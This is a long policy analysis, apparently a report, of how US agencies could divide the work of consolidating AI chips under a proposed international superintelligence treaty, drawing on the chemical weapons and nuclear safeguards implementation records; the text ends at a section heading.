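# Which agency should run AI chip consolidation, and how agencies should share the work

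## What a government would have to do to consolidate AI chips

Chip consolidation means moving AI chips into a small number of declared facilities where monitors can confirm that the chips are present and check what they are doing. AI chips are specialised processors that developers use to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. Training the most capable models takes thousands of chips at once, so a government that knows where the chips are has some control over what anyone can train.

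No treaty obliges a government to consolidate AI chips, but the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has proposed one in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with commentary. The team wants to stop anyone from building AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, at least until someone knows how to build such systems safely. It concedes that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, imposing costs on industry and giving up the American lead, and that the political will for it is missing.

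American policy in 2026 is still far from such a treaty. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments would meet by November for a new dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models and to open a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Neither step would govern where owners keep their chips. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

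### The duty in the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues measure computing power in H100-equivalents. One Nvidia H100, which performs 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, counts as 1, and other chips count for more or less according to their speed. A covered cluster is any set of connected AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as connected if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on tasks together over a network. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building total exactly 16 H100-equivalents, so they are not a covered cluster, but adding a third server would make all 24 chips part of one.

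Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so the duty would reach well beyond the large technology companies. The threshold of 16 comes from the draft's limits on training, which would require monitoring above 10^22 operations and prohibit training above 10^24. At 8-bit precision, using half their capacity, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach the monitored level in 7.3 days and the prohibited level only after two years. Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses and say the threshold may have to fall to 8.

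According to the team, the chips need to be gathered physically because today's chips lack the security features that would let inspectors monitor them remotely, and those features probably need another two to five years of development. Concentrating the chips would also make it easier for other states to disable them if a government broke the agreement. If remote monitoring matured, much of the moving and guarding might become unnecessary, which is a reason to be careful about building a large permanent organisation to do that work.

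Under Article V of the draft, each state has 120 days from entry into force to locate its covered clusters, gather them into declared facilities and file a register of them. Owners keep their property. A large data centre can stay where it is under monitoring, while the owner of a smaller cluster may have to send the chips to someone else's building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Under an appendix, clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents can generally stay if the owner can secure the site, and those below 1,000 must move. The appendix has no rule for clusters in between.

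The appendix's timetable also conflicts with the 120-day deadline in Article V. Authorities begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but they spend up to two years finding the smallest. A state that followed this timetable would miss the deadline by well over a year.

The draft treaty's Coalition Technical Body receives the registers, approves every planned transfer of chips, sets the methods for destroying them and coordinates inspections. An Executive Council oversees it. At first the council's only members are the United States and China, and each can veto the council's decisions. Member states do much of the inspecting themselves. For example, during consolidation in the United States, Chinese officials could accompany American ones to a data centre and watch a truck being loaded.

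Scher and colleagues do not say who should consolidate chips within a country. Article IX requires each state to create or empower a domestic agency to police limits on AI research, but for chips they refer only to "domestic authorities". Their commentary cites the 1998 act by which Congress carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for restricting private industry. To prepare for a treaty, they recommend an interagency group on chip-tracking technology and a White House-led organisation for AI strategy, but neither recommendation settles who would run consolidation. The notes to a parallel treaty text, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, are slightly more specific. They place a large data centre under the oversight of both the domestic government and the treaty body, but do not name a department either.

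### Ten jobs

To consolidate AI chips, a government would have to do ten jobs: write rules, find and register owners, receive declarations, host inspectors, move chips, guard them, destroy some, pay owners, punish evasion, and speak to the treaty body. Scher and colleagues don't list these jobs, but each follows from their treaty articles or their appendix on finding chips.

The agency would first have to write rules, because a company cannot obey a treaty article directly. The draft treaty leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex, and an owner with a mix of older processors needs to know how to count them. The agency needs authority from Congress to bind private owners. It also needs lawyers, and engineers who can tell whether two racks in neighbouring rooms form one cluster.

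The owners of smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents from their size and power draw. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. To find these smaller clusters, an agency would depend on compulsory reporting, sales records from chip makers and server vendors, interviews with the technicians who build data centres, and tips from insiders. It would need the power to demand records and enter premises, and investigators who can trace a chip through several resales.

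Receiving declarations is mostly record-keeping. The register must give the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of all chips in covered clusters, and the connections between them. The state must update it at least every 90 days. The register is sensitive because anyone who stole it would know where the country's computing power is. The agency needs the power to compel accurate filings and withhold them from the public, along with auditors and a secure database.

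The government would need a host team, the officials who accompany international inspectors at a site. The team can prepare for an ordinary visit, but the draft also provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Each country can face at most 20 of these a year, and the state must grant access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call. The government therefore needs legal power to bring foreign officials onto private property at a day's notice, and staff who know which screens and cabinets to cover before the inspectors enter.

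Custody is the physical control of surrendered chips, and it covers moving, guarding and destroying them. To move chips, an agency must be able to order their owner to hand them over for transport. It must notify the treaty body 14 days before the move, wait for approval and, if the treaty body asks, keep records of who held the chips at each point. It also needs somewhere to put them. Scher and colleagues expect that governments may have to build more data centre capacity first, so the agency needs staff who understand power supply and cooling as well as freight.

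Guarding starts before any truck arrives. Under the appendix, officials deploy to the major data centres on the first day to stop anyone smuggling chips out. They need authority to search people leaving and, at some sites, to use force, as well as skill in seals, tamper-proof cameras and network limits. An owner could not throw away a broken or surplus chip, because it counts as a working one until the treaty body has coordinated certification of its destruction. To destroy a chip, the agency needs legal control over it, an approved method and technicians who can show that nobody could repair what is left.

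The Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property, such as AI chips, for public use. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy the chips, or leave them with their owners and offer incentives such as subsidised electricity. Either way, Congress has to provide the money, and the agency needs valuers because a chip's price falls quickly once a newer model appears.

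Some owners will hide chips. The team estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. That range is too wide to plan by, but it suggests that an illegal market can operate at scale. To punish evasion, the government would need the power to impose fines and seize chips, criminal offences that only Congress can create, investigators trained for undercover work, and prosecutors. Communicating with the treaty body would take far fewer people. Under the draft treaty, a state that receives a complaint from another has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, so whoever holds this job must have authority to speak for the whole government and be able to get technical answers from other agencies quickly.

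### Who speaks, who leads, and who decides that

The national authority is the office a state names as its point of contact with a treaty body. The lead agency is responsible for a task and directs the other agencies working on it. One office can hold both roles, or a government can split them. For example, it might make its foreign ministry the national authority, since diplomats already deal with other states, and make a department with inspectors and engineers the lead agency. It might also name a national authority but no lead agency, and leave each job to whichever department already has the power to do it.

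Congress can make these assignments by statute. A statute can give an agency powers it lacks, create offences and authorise spending, and it normally stands until Congress changes it. A president can act faster by executive order, a written instruction to the executive branch, but an order can only direct the use of powers that the president or the agencies already have, and a later president can revoke it. A president could use an order to name the national authority, choose a lead agency and tell departments to share what they know about chip sales, but not to create a new crime of concealing a cluster or to spend money on compensation that Congress had not provided. These limits matter because of the 120-day deadline. If Congress had not legislated before the treaty took effect, the agencies would begin with only the powers they already had.

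### A test case in Ohio

An invented case helps compare ways to divide the ten jobs among agencies. A cloud company holds 4,096 H100s in a leased hall in Ohio. It rents some of them to a university and has a Defense Department contract for others.

The hall contains 256 times the threshold. At the 2025 price, the chips would cost about $128 million, and under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, they could complete a training run of the prohibited size in just under three days. The chips alone draw about 2.9 megawatts. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as only somewhat useful for clusters of around 1,000 chips and very useful at 10,000, so an agency would probably find this hall through sales records or the company's own report.

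A cluster of 4,096 chips falls between the sizes that the draft would leave in place and those it would move, so an official has to decide whether to move it. If the chips are moved, the landlord may lose a tenant, and the university's work stops until they are running elsewhere. If they stay, foreign inspectors will enter a hall where some of the machines do defence work. The draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities, but the sensitive chips are in the same building as the university's. The Defense Department may want the whole hall treated as sensitive, or its own chips moved out, and the company may object to paying for either.

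The United States could consolidate AI chips under any of four models, each with different officials in charge. It could divide the work among agencies as it does for the Chemical Weapons Convention, or as it does for nuclear safeguards, the accounting, reporting and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material. The Commerce Department could instead take the lead, or Congress could create a compute authority, a new agency to register, control and take custody of AI chips. All four models can be judged by who settles disputes between agencies, whether the responsible agency could enforce consolidation, how well it understands chips, how courts would treat its decisions, and how likely the industry is to steer it.

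## The chemical weapons model: State speaks, Commerce inspects, Defense destroys

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It covers private companies, as the draft chip agreement would, because ordinary chemical plants handle substances that can be made into weapons. Companies declare what they make, and inspectors from the treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), then visit some of the plants.

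The United States divides this work by function. The State Department is the national authority and speaks to the OPCW. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, writes the rules for industry and hosts the inspectors. The Defense Department destroyed the government's own weapons, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates crimes.

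The best argument for this arrangement is that each department got a job close to one it already did. State deals with foreign governments every day. Commerce already licensed chemical exports, so it knew the companies and was used to keeping their secrets. The military had escorted foreign inspectors under other arms control treaties since the late 1980s. Nobody had to create a new agency, and each department kept its staff and powers.

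The division also lets State check Commerce. Commerce works closely with industry and might write lenient rules, but State, which has to answer to other governments, must approve them.

Agencies could divide most of the ten jobs in chip consolidation the same way. Commerce would write the rules, find owners, receive declarations and host inspectors. Defense would move, guard and destroy chips, the FBI would pursue people who hid them, and State would speak to the treaty body. The model offers no obvious agency to pay owners, because the chemical programme never had to buy anyone's property on a large scale.

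### The statute and the order

Congress made only one of these assignments itself. In the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, it told the President to name State as the national authority. The relevant section, *Designation of United States National Authority* in the U.S. Code, makes the Secretary of State the authority's director. The authority has to deal with the OPCW and other member states, and to carry out the Act in coordination with an interagency group. The group consists of the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense and Energy, the Attorney General, and any other agency heads the President thinks necessary. Congress told the President to decide by executive order who would write the rules for industry.

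President Clinton issued Executive Order 13128, the White House's *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1999), on 25 June 1999. Sections 1 and 2 repeat what Congress had already decided, that State is the national authority and coordinates with the interagency group. Under Section 3, Commerce issues the reporting rules for industry, but State sets the deadline for them and, in coordination with the group, must review and approve them before Commerce can publish them.

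Section 4 lists Commerce's enforcement powers. Commerce can obtain and execute warrants to inspect the sites its regulations cover, suspend or revoke a violator's export privileges, and run most of the proceedings for civil penalties. State also has a part in those proceedings, and its regulations, in the eCFR's *Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements*, describe both departments as enforcing the penalties.

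Section 5 authorises State, Defense, Commerce and Energy to carry out any other functions the treaty requires, but doesn't divide them among the departments. Section 6 lets all four help private plants prepare for inspections. Under section 7, State decides with the group whether releasing a company's confidential information would serve the national interest. Section 8 puts Commerce in charge of restricting chemical imports.

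Under section 9, if an agency's investigation under the order turns up a possible breach of the criminal ban on chemical weapons, the agency must refer it to the FBI. The FBI then coordinates with the agency and reports back on any action it takes. (In *Bond v. United States*, the Supreme Court later refused to apply the ban to a local poisoning.) Section 10 denies private parties any right to enforce the order, so a company could not use the order to sue Commerce for acting without State's approval.

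The order has no procedure for breaking a deadlock. State coordinates the group, but its approval power over Commerce's reporting rules doesn't extend to, for example, a dispute between Commerce and Defense over who should host inspectors at a particular plant.

### An inspection, step by step

An industry inspection begins when the OPCW notifies State. Under *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, State must then send written notice to the plant's owner and operator, within six hours if possible. The notice states why the OPCW chose the plant, when the inspection will start and who the inspectors are. At the same time, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, BIS writes to ask whether the company consents and whether it wants help preparing.

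Under *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, the company may refuse the inspection "for any reason or no reason". The government must then get an administrative warrant from a federal judge by filing an affidavit. The affidavit must show, among other things, that the convention is in force, that the plant has to report its activities and that the OPCW followed its own selection procedures. For most types of plant, it must also show that the site has had no more than one routine inspection that year. If the affidavit is complete, the judge must issue the warrant promptly. Wilfully obstructing an authorised inspection is unlawful, and *Title 22* sets a fine of up to $25,000 for each violation.

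If the company asks for help, BIS officials arrive before the inspectors. They help staff cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, remove papers and plan a route that avoids trade secrets. The company has to identify those secrets itself, and the government treats information as confidential only if someone has pointed it out.

A host team led by Commerce accompanies the inspectors. State coordinates the choice of its members, who must include an FBI agent. Congress barred staff of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration from these visits, so a company has less reason to fear that an OPCW inspection will lead to a fine for something unrelated. A chip statute could exclude tax or competition officials, for example, for the same reason.

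The company first briefs the inspectors for up to three hours. They then tour the site, look at the production equipment and check records against the declaration. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by their danger and commercial use. A visit can last up to 96 hours at a plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals, which are fairly dangerous but not made in large commercial quantities, and up to 24 hours at plants with lower-risk chemicals. If the inspectors ask to see more than the company wants to show, the leader of the host team decides whether the request is reasonable.

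Before they leave, the inspectors draft their preliminary findings. The host team and the company check the draft for errors, and the leaders of the inspection and host teams sign it. The OPCW sends its final report to State about two weeks after the inspectors return to The Hague, and BIS gives the company a copy. The company has 90 days from the end of the inspection to tell BIS how much the inspection cost.

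Much of this would suit a data centre inspection, but two provisions would be hard to copy. One bars inspections from extending to research data unless the convention requires it. An inspector of AI chips would most want to see records of what the chips have been computing, and those records are often research data.

The other difficulty is getting a warrant for a challenge inspection, an inspection that one state requests of a site in another. If the site's owner refuses consent, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. A complaint from Beijing might not contain enough evidence to persuade an American judge within the 24 hours that the draft chip agreement allows. The President may also refuse any chemical inspection that he determines may threaten national security, a power that would be hard to reconcile with a duty to open suspected sites within a day.

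### Sites outside Commerce's reach

BIS leads inspections only at sites that the Defense and Energy departments neither own nor lease. (The handbook uses Defense's newer name, the Department of War.) BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, included this limit in its original rules, the *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999). The rules exclude both departments' facilities, including those that contractors run for them, and any other agency can exclude its own by notifying State.

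The exclusion makes sense because Commerce's reporting rules, warrants and fines are meant to compel private owners. The Defense Department can open its own buildings without them, by giving orders to its staff and writing inspection duties into its contracts. It also knows what inside is secret. A Commerce official leading foreign inspectors through a weapons laboratory would have to keep asking Defense what the inspectors could see.

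While the bureau was drafting the rules, someone asked what would happen at a plant that the government owned but leased to a private company. The bureau answered that its rules would apply if the company could decide independently what to use the plant for. So where public and private work share a site, which agency leads can depend on the terms of a lease as well as on who owns the site.

### The record since 2000

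The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a five-year review of its own work, is the fullest account of the early years. By February 2006, the bureau had submitted about 7,400 declarations and amendments and hosted 67 inspections. More than 640 plant sites had to file declarations, and 97% of those were open to inspection. The bureau reported that it had shown full compliance at every plant the OPCW visited.

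The programme turned out smaller than Commerce had expected. Before the Senate voted on the convention, the head of the Bureau of Export Administration forecast in testimony that about 2,000 plant sites would submit declarations and that there would be about 40 routine inspections a year. There were about 12 inspections a year. Each cost the company about $24,000 on average, 55% less than the bureau had predicted in 1999.

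Host teams had 6 to 8 members from Commerce and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Defense Department office that supplied trained escorts, as well as the FBI agent. After five years of working with these escorts, BIS planned to take over their job by the end of 2006, which it thought would reduce each team by one or two people. Commerce had therefore started without all the skills it needed and relied on Defense for the rest while it learned. This is good evidence that agencies' roles can change over time even when work is divided by function.

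In the first 18 months, American officials and OPCW inspectors disagreed over how much of a site the inspectors could see. The bureau says that tours of the whole site and clearer guidance on its boundaries resolved this. The bureau also answered 338 requests from companies that were unsure whether the rules covered their chemicals. Owners of mixed or ageing processors would need a similar service.

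The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, written for the 2025 renewal of the bureau's reporting forms, gives more recent figures of 654 filings and 21 inspections. Each inspection cost the government $24,731 on average, and the whole programme cost about $944,000 a year, including three full-time employees to handle declarations. The bureau asked for public comments on the renewal and received none.

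Companies reported an average cost of $11,928 per inspection, about half the earlier figure. However, the bureau also estimates that each inspection takes a company 577 hours, which would cost about $32,600 at the hourly rate it uses elsewhere in the statement. The actual cost may therefore be nearly three times what companies report, though still small for a chemical manufacturer.

The arrangement has lasted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* page lists a December 2026 deadline for some plants to file forms, more than 27 years after Clinton signed the order. But the programme has demanded much less than chip consolidation would. Inspectors visit a plant for a few days, and the owner keeps the plant and the chemicals. The closest parallel to watching a cluster of chips would be permanent monitoring with instruments, which the convention allows at plants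 that make the most dangerous chemicals, but the OPCW has never done this at a commercial site in the United States.

### Destroying the Army's own weapons

The Army finished destroying the American stockpile of chemical weapons in July 2023, more than 16 years after the convention's original ten-year deadline of April 2007. Executive Order 13128 contains no specific provisions for this task. The Army already held the weapons at its own storage sites.

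The government owned the weapons, so it could start without the powers it needed over industry. It did not have to search for owners, ask for consent or agree on a price. In *Still Rudderless* (1999), the arms control researcher Amy Smithson wrote that the United States had declared its military chemical sites and opened them to inspectors, but the declaration for private industry was still missing.

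Defense did not make inspections easy, though. Smithson describes an early inspection to which inspectors brought the wrong plug adapter. American officials refused to lend them one or let them buy one at a nearby shop, because the OPCW had not listed it as approved equipment. A more serious dispute was over how many weapons inspectors could tag with tamperproof markers, which let them track each weapon until the Army destroys it. American officials offered two munitions per storage building, and the two sides settled on three. Smithson thought three was too few for a building that held weapons filled with two different chemical agents.

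The officials' motive was partly practical. They assumed that inspectors would take a sample from every tagged weapon, and sampling was expensive and could delay destruction. Storing chips in a Defense warehouse could cause a similar dispute. Chinese inspectors would want to check enough serial numbers to be sure that nobody had replaced working chips with broken ones, while the officers running the warehouse would want to get on with their work.

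Private chips would also bring problems that the Army never faced with chemical weapons. An H100 has a lawful use and a resale price, and its owner may have borrowed money to buy it. The government would need legal control of the chip before the Army could destroy it, and would owe the owner compensation. The Army's experience is relevant to guarding dangerous stock and proving its destruction, but not to taking property from owners who want to keep it.

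The 1998 Act lets owners sue for property that the government takes under the convention. However, its procedure in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code was written for a much narrower loss, because Congress was worried about formulas leaking from factories. An owner must prove that inspectors or officials disclosed or took its proprietary information without authorisation, and the court then considers factors such as whether the information was available elsewhere. A chip statute would need a separate procedure for valuing hardware and a budget for buying it.

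### Thirty-two months late

The main objection to the chemical weapons model is that it started very late. The United States was due to file its industry declarations in July 1997 but did not do so until March 2000. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*, the OPCW had scheduled American inspections for 1999 and had to move some of them to other countries, whose governments resented it. Smithson reports that Italy, China, France and Germany threatened to stop inspections on their own territory until the United States declared its industry. A chip agreement that began with only the United States and China might not survive a similar threat.

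How much of this counts against dividing the work depends on what caused the delay. The dates separate it into four periods.

| Period | Length | What the government was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| Late July 1997 to 21 October 1998 | 15 months | The Act |
| 21 October 1998 to 25 June 1999 | 8 months | The order assigning work to agencies |
| 25 June to 30 December 1999 | 6 months | Commerce's regulations |
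| 30 December 1999 to 30 March 2000 | 3 months | Declarations from companies |

Nearly half the time passed before there was a statute. Smithson blames neglect and political games by both Congress and the White House. But the Clinton administration had a draft bill before the Senate approved the convention, and the head of the export bureau testified that Congress should pass it as soon as possible after the vote. This delay had little to do with how the agencies shared the work, since a single powerful agency would also have had to wait for the law.

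The agencies are to blame for some of the next eight months, when, according to Smithson, they squabbled over rank. Probably not all of this time was lost, because Commerce's draft regulations were already with the White House budget office when Clinton signed the order, and Commerce published them less than a month later. It then had to read comments from 18 respondents and revise the text, as any regulator would. So the quarrel accounts for at most a quarter of the delay.

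Defenders of the model can add that the quarrel happened only once. Commerce had tested its declaration forms with companies before ratification, so it was ready to do its part once the rest of the system was in place. After the order settled each agency's jurisdiction, the United States filed its declarations within about nine months and hosted its first industry inspection in May 2000. Another government could learn from this and name the responsible agencies in the statute.

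This is a fair defence of the chemical programme, but it is less reassuring for chips. The order came 247 days after the Act, and Commerce took another 188 days to put its regulations into effect as an interim rule. Either delay alone would have exceeded the draft agreement's 120-day deadline. The model could work for chips only if Congress and the agencies had agreed on how to divide the work, and drafted the rules, before the treaty took effect.

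The order did not solve every problem. As inspections were about to begin, Commerce cited a shortage of money and staff and planned to host far fewer than the OPCW wanted, according to the Arms Control Association. It would not host two teams at once or support inspections less than a week apart. State handled relations with the OPCW, but the number of inspections the country could host depended on Commerce's budget, and nothing in the order lets State give Commerce more staff.

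The convention does not require this separation. Britain's national authority is part of its energy ministry, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, whose *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* covers declarations, inspections and licensing together. A minister there can weigh a promise to the OPCW against the staff available to keep it, whereas in Washington two cabinet secretaries have to agree.

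### The hall in Ohio

Suppose Congress had copied the chemical weapons model for chips. The cloud company in Ohio files a declaration of its 4,096 H100s with BIS, which checks it and passes it to State for the treaty body. When inspectors want to visit, State notifies both the landlord and the company, and BIS asks for the company's consent. BIS officials help cover the university's screens and plan a route through the hall. An FBI agent comes along, and so does someone from the Defense Department who knows which machines do the department's work. This part of the model would probably work well, because the visit would be much like one to a chemical plant with a sensitive customer.

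It is less clear who should lead the host team. If the Defense Department only buys computing time on machines that the company runs, the hall is a private site and BIS leads. If the department leases a room in the building, that room is a government facility and falls outside Commerce's rules. But the treaty would still count all the chips in the hall as one cluster, so the inspectors might have to change hosts partway through inspecting it.

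The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Lessons learned from industry inspections* draws the boundary between chemical plants on a shared site by who controls operations, such as budgets and production planning, rather than by ownership alone. A similar test would keep the university's chips with BIS even if Defense ran its own machines next door. But Defense could shift the boundary by turning its service contract into a lease, and it might want to if it distrusted how BIS handled inspectors.

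The company would next need to know whether its chips have to move. The draft agreement has no rule for clusters in this range, so Commerce would need to write one, with State's approval and advice from a group that includes Defense. The agencies could still disagree about how to apply the rule to this hall. Commerce might want to leave the chips where they are to spare the company the expense of moving them, while Defense might prefer a site it could guard more easily. State could ask them to agree, but under an order like Clinton's it would have no clear power to choose between them.

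If the decision were to move the chips, State would notify the treaty body 14 days ahead and Defense would transport them. The chemical weapons model doesn't specify who pays for $128 million of hardware if the government keeps or destroys it. Under the takings procedure in the 1998 Act, the company would have to notify State a year before suing in the Court of Federal Claims, while State looked for a diplomatic remedy. A newer chip might be on sale by then, and the company and the government would be disputing what the old chips had been worth.

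## The nuclear model: each site answers to its usual regulator, or to the Energy Department

Under the chemical weapons model, Commerce, Defense and State would each have a different task at the Ohio hall, so all three could end up in one argument over it. For nuclear safeguards, American agencies divide the work by site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) covers the civilian facilities it licenses, the Energy and Defense departments cover their own sites, and Commerce covers nearly all the others. Each agency writes the rules for its sites, reviews their reports and accompanies inspectors from the treaty body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

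The main advantage of this model is that the usual regulator already knows the site. After years of regulating a fuel plant, an agency knows what the plant makes, which rooms are dangerous and which processes the company keeps secret. According to the NRC, it is the only federal agency that both oversees the kinds of commercial plant the IAEA inspects and has experience helping with those inspections. The NRC also raises its licensees' concerns about trade secrets and disruption to their work, both in Washington and abroad.

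The nuclear model also requires fewer officials to agree. The State Department must approve Commerce's reporting rules for chemical plants, but no department has that power over the NRC's safeguards rules, so a dispute about one kind of site need not delay the others. If agencies divided chip consolidation this way, Energy would register and guard the clusters at its national laboratories, Defense would do the same on its bases, and an owner would deal with one agency for everything from registering chips to shipping them.

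### An order with no lead agency

In 1980, the United States agreed to IAEA safeguards on civilian sites. The Additional Protocol, which took effect on 6 January 2009, widened the IAEA's access. Companies now also declare related research, uranium mining, the manufacture of nuclear equipment and some of their trade. The IAEA can check these declarations through short-notice visits, known as complementary access.

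For the Additional Protocol, Congress left the division of work among agencies entirely to the President. The 2006 act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, only directs the President to choose the agency or agencies that will write and enforce the rules, whereas the 1998 chemical weapons act made the State Department the national authority. President George W. Bush made the choice on 4 February 2008 in Executive Order 13458, the White House's *Implementation of the Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the United States* (2008).

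The order is very short. Section 1 directs State, Defense, Commerce, Energy, the Attorney General, the NRC and any other appropriate agency each to issue and enforce whatever rules the protocol requires. Section 2 lets Commerce get warrants for places covered by its own rules. Section 3 directs State to notify Congress when the act requires it, and lets the agencies perform any remaining functions "in accordance with subsequent directives". The order names no lead agency, sets up no interagency group, and doesn't list which agency is responsible for which sites.

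The agencies' regulations set those boundaries. Under the NRC's 2008 rule, which amended Part 75 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC covers its licensees and those of states that license nuclear material under agreements with it. The exceptions are facilities where Energy or Defense has the lead. Commerce's rules are in Parts 781 to 786 of title 15, where *Scope of the APR* applies them to every person and place in the United States except sites under the NRC and those of Energy, Defense, State and the Central Intelligence Agency. A new kind of private site therefore falls to Commerce by default, which is sensible because nobody has to argue over which agency is responsible for it.

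The two civilian regulators finished at nearly the same time. Commerce published its rules on 31 October 2008, and the NRC's took effect on 23 December, two weeks before the protocol did. The United States avoided repeating the embarrassment of its chemical weapons declarations, which it filed 32 months late. But it had signed the protocol in June 1998 and had no deadline for bringing it into force. Bush did not issue his order until 413 days after the act. It is encouraging that the regulators wrote their rules in parallel, but agencies facing the draft chip agreement's 120-day deadline would need to write most of theirs before the treaty took effect.

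### One declaration and one visit

A company that makes equipment for nuclear fuel plants and reports annually must get its forms to Commerce by 31 January. Commerce runs the Additional Protocol Reporting System, a national database that combines information from Commerce, the NRC and Energy. The NRC's *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* explains that the NRC and Commerce use common forms, and that NRC licensees send theirs on paper to Commerce's Treaty Compliance Division. Federal agencies compile and review the entries, Congress also reviews them, and the declaration must reach the IAEA by 15 May.

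Dividing work by site could leave the treaty body with several declarations in different formats. This arrangement addresses that problem by having Commerce collect the NRC's forms, without giving it authority over the NRC's licensees. But a form filed on the last permitted day has 104 days to reach the IAEA, while the draft chip agreement requires a state to update its whole register every 90 days. A chip register could keep the shared database, but there probably wouldn't be time for Congress to review each update.

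If the IAEA finds an apparent inconsistency in the company's declaration, it must normally give the United States a chance to explain before asking for a visit, under Commerce's current rules, set out in the eCFR's *Complementary Access*. BIS passes the question to the company, which usually has 15 days to answer. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the IAEA can request a visit with at least 24 hours' notice. BIS then writes to the company, which has four hours to consent and to ask for help preparing.

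If the company refuses or doesn't reply, BIS applies for an administrative warrant. Under the U.S. Code, the government's affidavit must justify the choice of site either with specific evidence, amounting to probable cause, that a report is wrong, or by showing that officials picked the site under a general plan with neutral criteria. The second option would be useful for chips because inspectors could choose clusters by size or at random, without evidence against anyone. A challenge inspection of a particular warehouse would still need probable cause, as it would under the chemical weapons model.

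When the inspectors arrive, the company has up to an hour to brief them on safety and the site's layout. They can then look around, take radiation measurements and read relevant records. As at a chemical plant, the leader of the host team judges each request, and the team can cover equipment or remove papers. If that prevents the inspectors from answering their question, the team must make every reasonable effort to offer another way to answer it. Research data are again normally off limits, but the team leader can allow access if the visit's purpose requires it, and this discretion would matter a great deal for chips.

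The inspectors can't remove documents or samples without the host team's consent. The IAEA reports what it did within 60 days, and any findings within 30 days of reaching them. BIS passes the results to the company as far as it can and, under the Code of Federal Regulations, sends a letter listing anything the company must correct.

At a licensed reactor or fuel plant, the NRC would make the call and accompany the inspectors. The NRC's *Additional Protocol: Frequently Asked Questions* gives the general rule that the agency associated with a location is responsible for the visit. The owner knows which agency is in charge, even if others send people to help protect secrets.

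Safeguards visits are already as quick as the challenge inspections in the draft chip agreement. When the protocol requires access within two hours, the statute lets officials enter without consent or a warrant, as far as the Constitution allows. However, the IAEA can visit a place the United States has not declared only if the United States agrees. Under the draft chip agreement, a state could not refuse an inspection once the Executive Council had called for it.

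### The ledger of nuclear material

The Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System is a closer model for a register of chips than the reporting system at Commerce, because it records the nuclear material itself rather than activities and places. The database covers government and private stocks, domestic shipments, and imports and exports. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, manages it. The NRC helps pay for it, and contractors do the daily work. According to the NNSA, the database's records go back to the 1940s.

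Rubenstone, Tabatabai and Hembree, in *Management of Accountable Nuclear Material*, describe the system from the contractors' side. It processes more than half a million records a year and produces nearly 10,000 reports. Software checks each submission for errors. Analysts then check it again, call the site about discrepancies, and periodically compare the records with a physical count. Some government sites still send electronic copies of old paper forms, which analysts may have to retype.

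A chip register would need the same regular checks and counts. One agency could run it with data from several others, so dividing consolidation by site would not require a separate register for each regulator.

Audits have found problems where two agencies share responsibility for the same material. Energy has lent or leased nuclear material to universities, companies and other outside users since the 1950s. Energy still owns the material, but the NRC regulates the way many borrowers look after it. In 2001, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Audit Report* counted more than 300 outside facilities holding such material and noted apparent inaccuracies in the database that tracks it. The inspector general warned that Energy could not fully correct them without cooperation from the NRC and its licensees.

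The inspector general returned to the problem in *The Department's Management of Nuclear Materials Provided to Domestic Licensees* (2009). By September 2007 the number of facilities had fallen to 101. Government Executive's *IG* (2009) reports that the department could not account for material at 15 locations. Several institutions had told the department in 2004 that they held less than its records showed, and officials had written off significant quantities without investigating.

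These audits are old and cover only loans, not the whole national stock. But consolidation would deliberately create the same situation, because a university's chips might move into a company's data center or a government laboratory while the university still owned them. If one agency supervised the owner and another supervised the building, each could assume that the other had checked the serial numbers.

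### Thirteen inspected sites

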